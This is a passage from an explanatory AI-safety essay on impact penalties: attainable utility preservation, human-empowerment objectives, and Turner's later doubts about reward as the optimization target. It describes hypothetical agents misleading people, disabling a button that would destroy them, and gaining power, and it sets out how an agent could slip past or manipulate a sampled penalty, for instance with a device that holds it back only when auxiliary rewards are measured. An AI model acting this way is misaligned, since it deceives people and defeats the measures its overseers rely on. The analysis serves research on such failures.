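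Their learning algorithm also draws random goals for each person to estimate the sum. If a person can achieve 10 out of 20 goals with certainty, a single draw gives an estimate of either 20 or 0, when the correct sum is 10. One sampled goal is therefore a poor measure of a person's power too, so the algorithm has to average over many draws.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar measure from a list of axioms, without new experiments. Like Filan, they object that AUP measures the agent's abilities rather than people's, and they extend the objection to relative reachability. Their own measure needs a model of how people would act on each possible goal. They warn that errors in training this model could lead to wishful thinking, and the robot might then overestimate how much power people have.

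They also expect the robot to do some things that many people would dislike. It may mislead people about one another when false beliefs help them achieve their goals. It will usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because permanently losing its help would leave people with less power. It may also gain more power than the people it assists, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. AUP can overlook a person's loss of power and this approach can overlook a robot's gain, so a designer who worries about both would have to measure the robot's power as well as people's.

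### Searching for what the penalty misses

The probabilities of detecting a change, here and in the earlier calculations, apply only when the action doesn't depend on which rewards the designer drew. An agent trained to maximize its task reward minus the penalty doesn't meet this condition, because training favours actions that the particular sample misses.

Suppose the agent has 100 lasting states and can choose among 100 actions, each of which would add a different set of ten. For each action, there is about a 6% chance that none of thirty sampled rewards will detect the added states, so about six of the 100 actions will go undetected. If the added states help with the task, the agent does best to take one of those six. The same problem arises when scientists test a hundred hypotheses and publish only the few that pass.

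More rewards can offset this kind of selection. With about 80, the chance that any of the 100 actions escapes would be at most 5%, and each doubling of the number of actions requires only about seven more rewards. However, this calculation assumes that the actions are fixed in advance and unrelated to the penalty.

A capable agent might also find plans that manipulate the measurement. For example, it could build a device that holds it back whenever it pursues an auxiliary reward, but not when it pursues its task. The auxiliary values could then stay the same while the agent became far better at its task. Adding more auxiliary rewards wouldn't reveal this if the device responded to all of them. More generally, k auxiliary rewards give only k numbers, and a great many policies produce the same k numbers. Optimizing for the task then selects whichever of those policies gains most in ways the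 numbers don't measure.

This is the main argument for penalizing gains in the agent's ability to pursue its own main goal. Power is useful to the agent because it helps with that goal, so the agent can't easily hide the gain without giving up the benefit. The device above would fail because it would have to hold the agent back from its own task.

Attainable value is a poor measure of this gain, though, because it already includes whatever the agent could seize later. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent makes one widget per step, but it can spend one step taking over a factory and then make ten per step. Taking over now is worth 990, and waiting one step first is worth about 981. The difference is less than 1%, although the takeover multiplies output by ten. Comparing the two after a longer period of inaction helps only if the opportunity lapses or somebody intervenes in the meantime. The designers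 would need to measure what the agent can earn with the resources it already has, so they would have to distinguish using those resources from acquiring more.

Using the agent's own goal as the auxiliary reward also doesn't protect things that goal ignores, as the SafeLife test showed. Penalizing gains in the agent's ability to achieve its main goal could at best help guard against the agent gaining power, and the designers would still need other rewards to protect vases.

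Another response is to optimize less hard. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss subtle aspects of power, so their robot favours better actions without always choosing the best. In their experiment, an action that scores 10% worse than another is still 62% as likely, and an action that scores twice as badly is about 3% as likely. This makes the robot less likely to exploit errors in the measure, but it will also fairly often take an action that it correctly rates as slightly worse.

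### Turner's later reservations

By 2021 Turner had lost much of his enthusiasm for using impact penalties on very capable systems, even if the measurement problems could be solved. On AXRP, he described λ as a knob that sets how much impact a system may have. If a cautious setting makes the system less useful, competing firms will be under pressure to allow a little more impact, and it takes only one firm to allow too much. He also said the approach doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of getting training to produce a system that pursues the intended objective. His dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, states that it offers no reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

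Turner developed the worry about training in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. It calls an agent a reward optimizer if the agent gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would qualify if it chose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that training with rewards needn't produce such an agent. Rewards determine how training changes the network, but the trained network may pursue something else, or nothing that resembles a single goal. A note from September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without a model of the world.

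Others dispute how widely this applies. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms these are.

The essay weakens the theory's forecasts about trained systems. It also matters for AUP, but its implications depend on how designers apply the penalty. The planning agents in the 2019 gridworlds calculated the penalty before they acted, so it constrained them wherever their model and Q-values were accurate. The SafeLife agent learned its task through PPO, with the penalty included in its training reward. Once trained, the network chooses actions without calculating any penalty, so on an unfamiliar level it will avoid damage only to the extent that the habits it learned in training carry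 over.

The argument for penalizing gains toward the agent's main goal is even weaker if Turner is right. Designers can calculate attainable value for the reward function they wrote. But if training has left the agent with a different goal, the agent can gain power to pursue that goal without changing its attainable value for the written reward. Random auxiliary rewards are less vulnerable to this problem because they don't depend on knowing the agent's goal, and a varied sample may include some rewards that benefit from the resources the agent gains.
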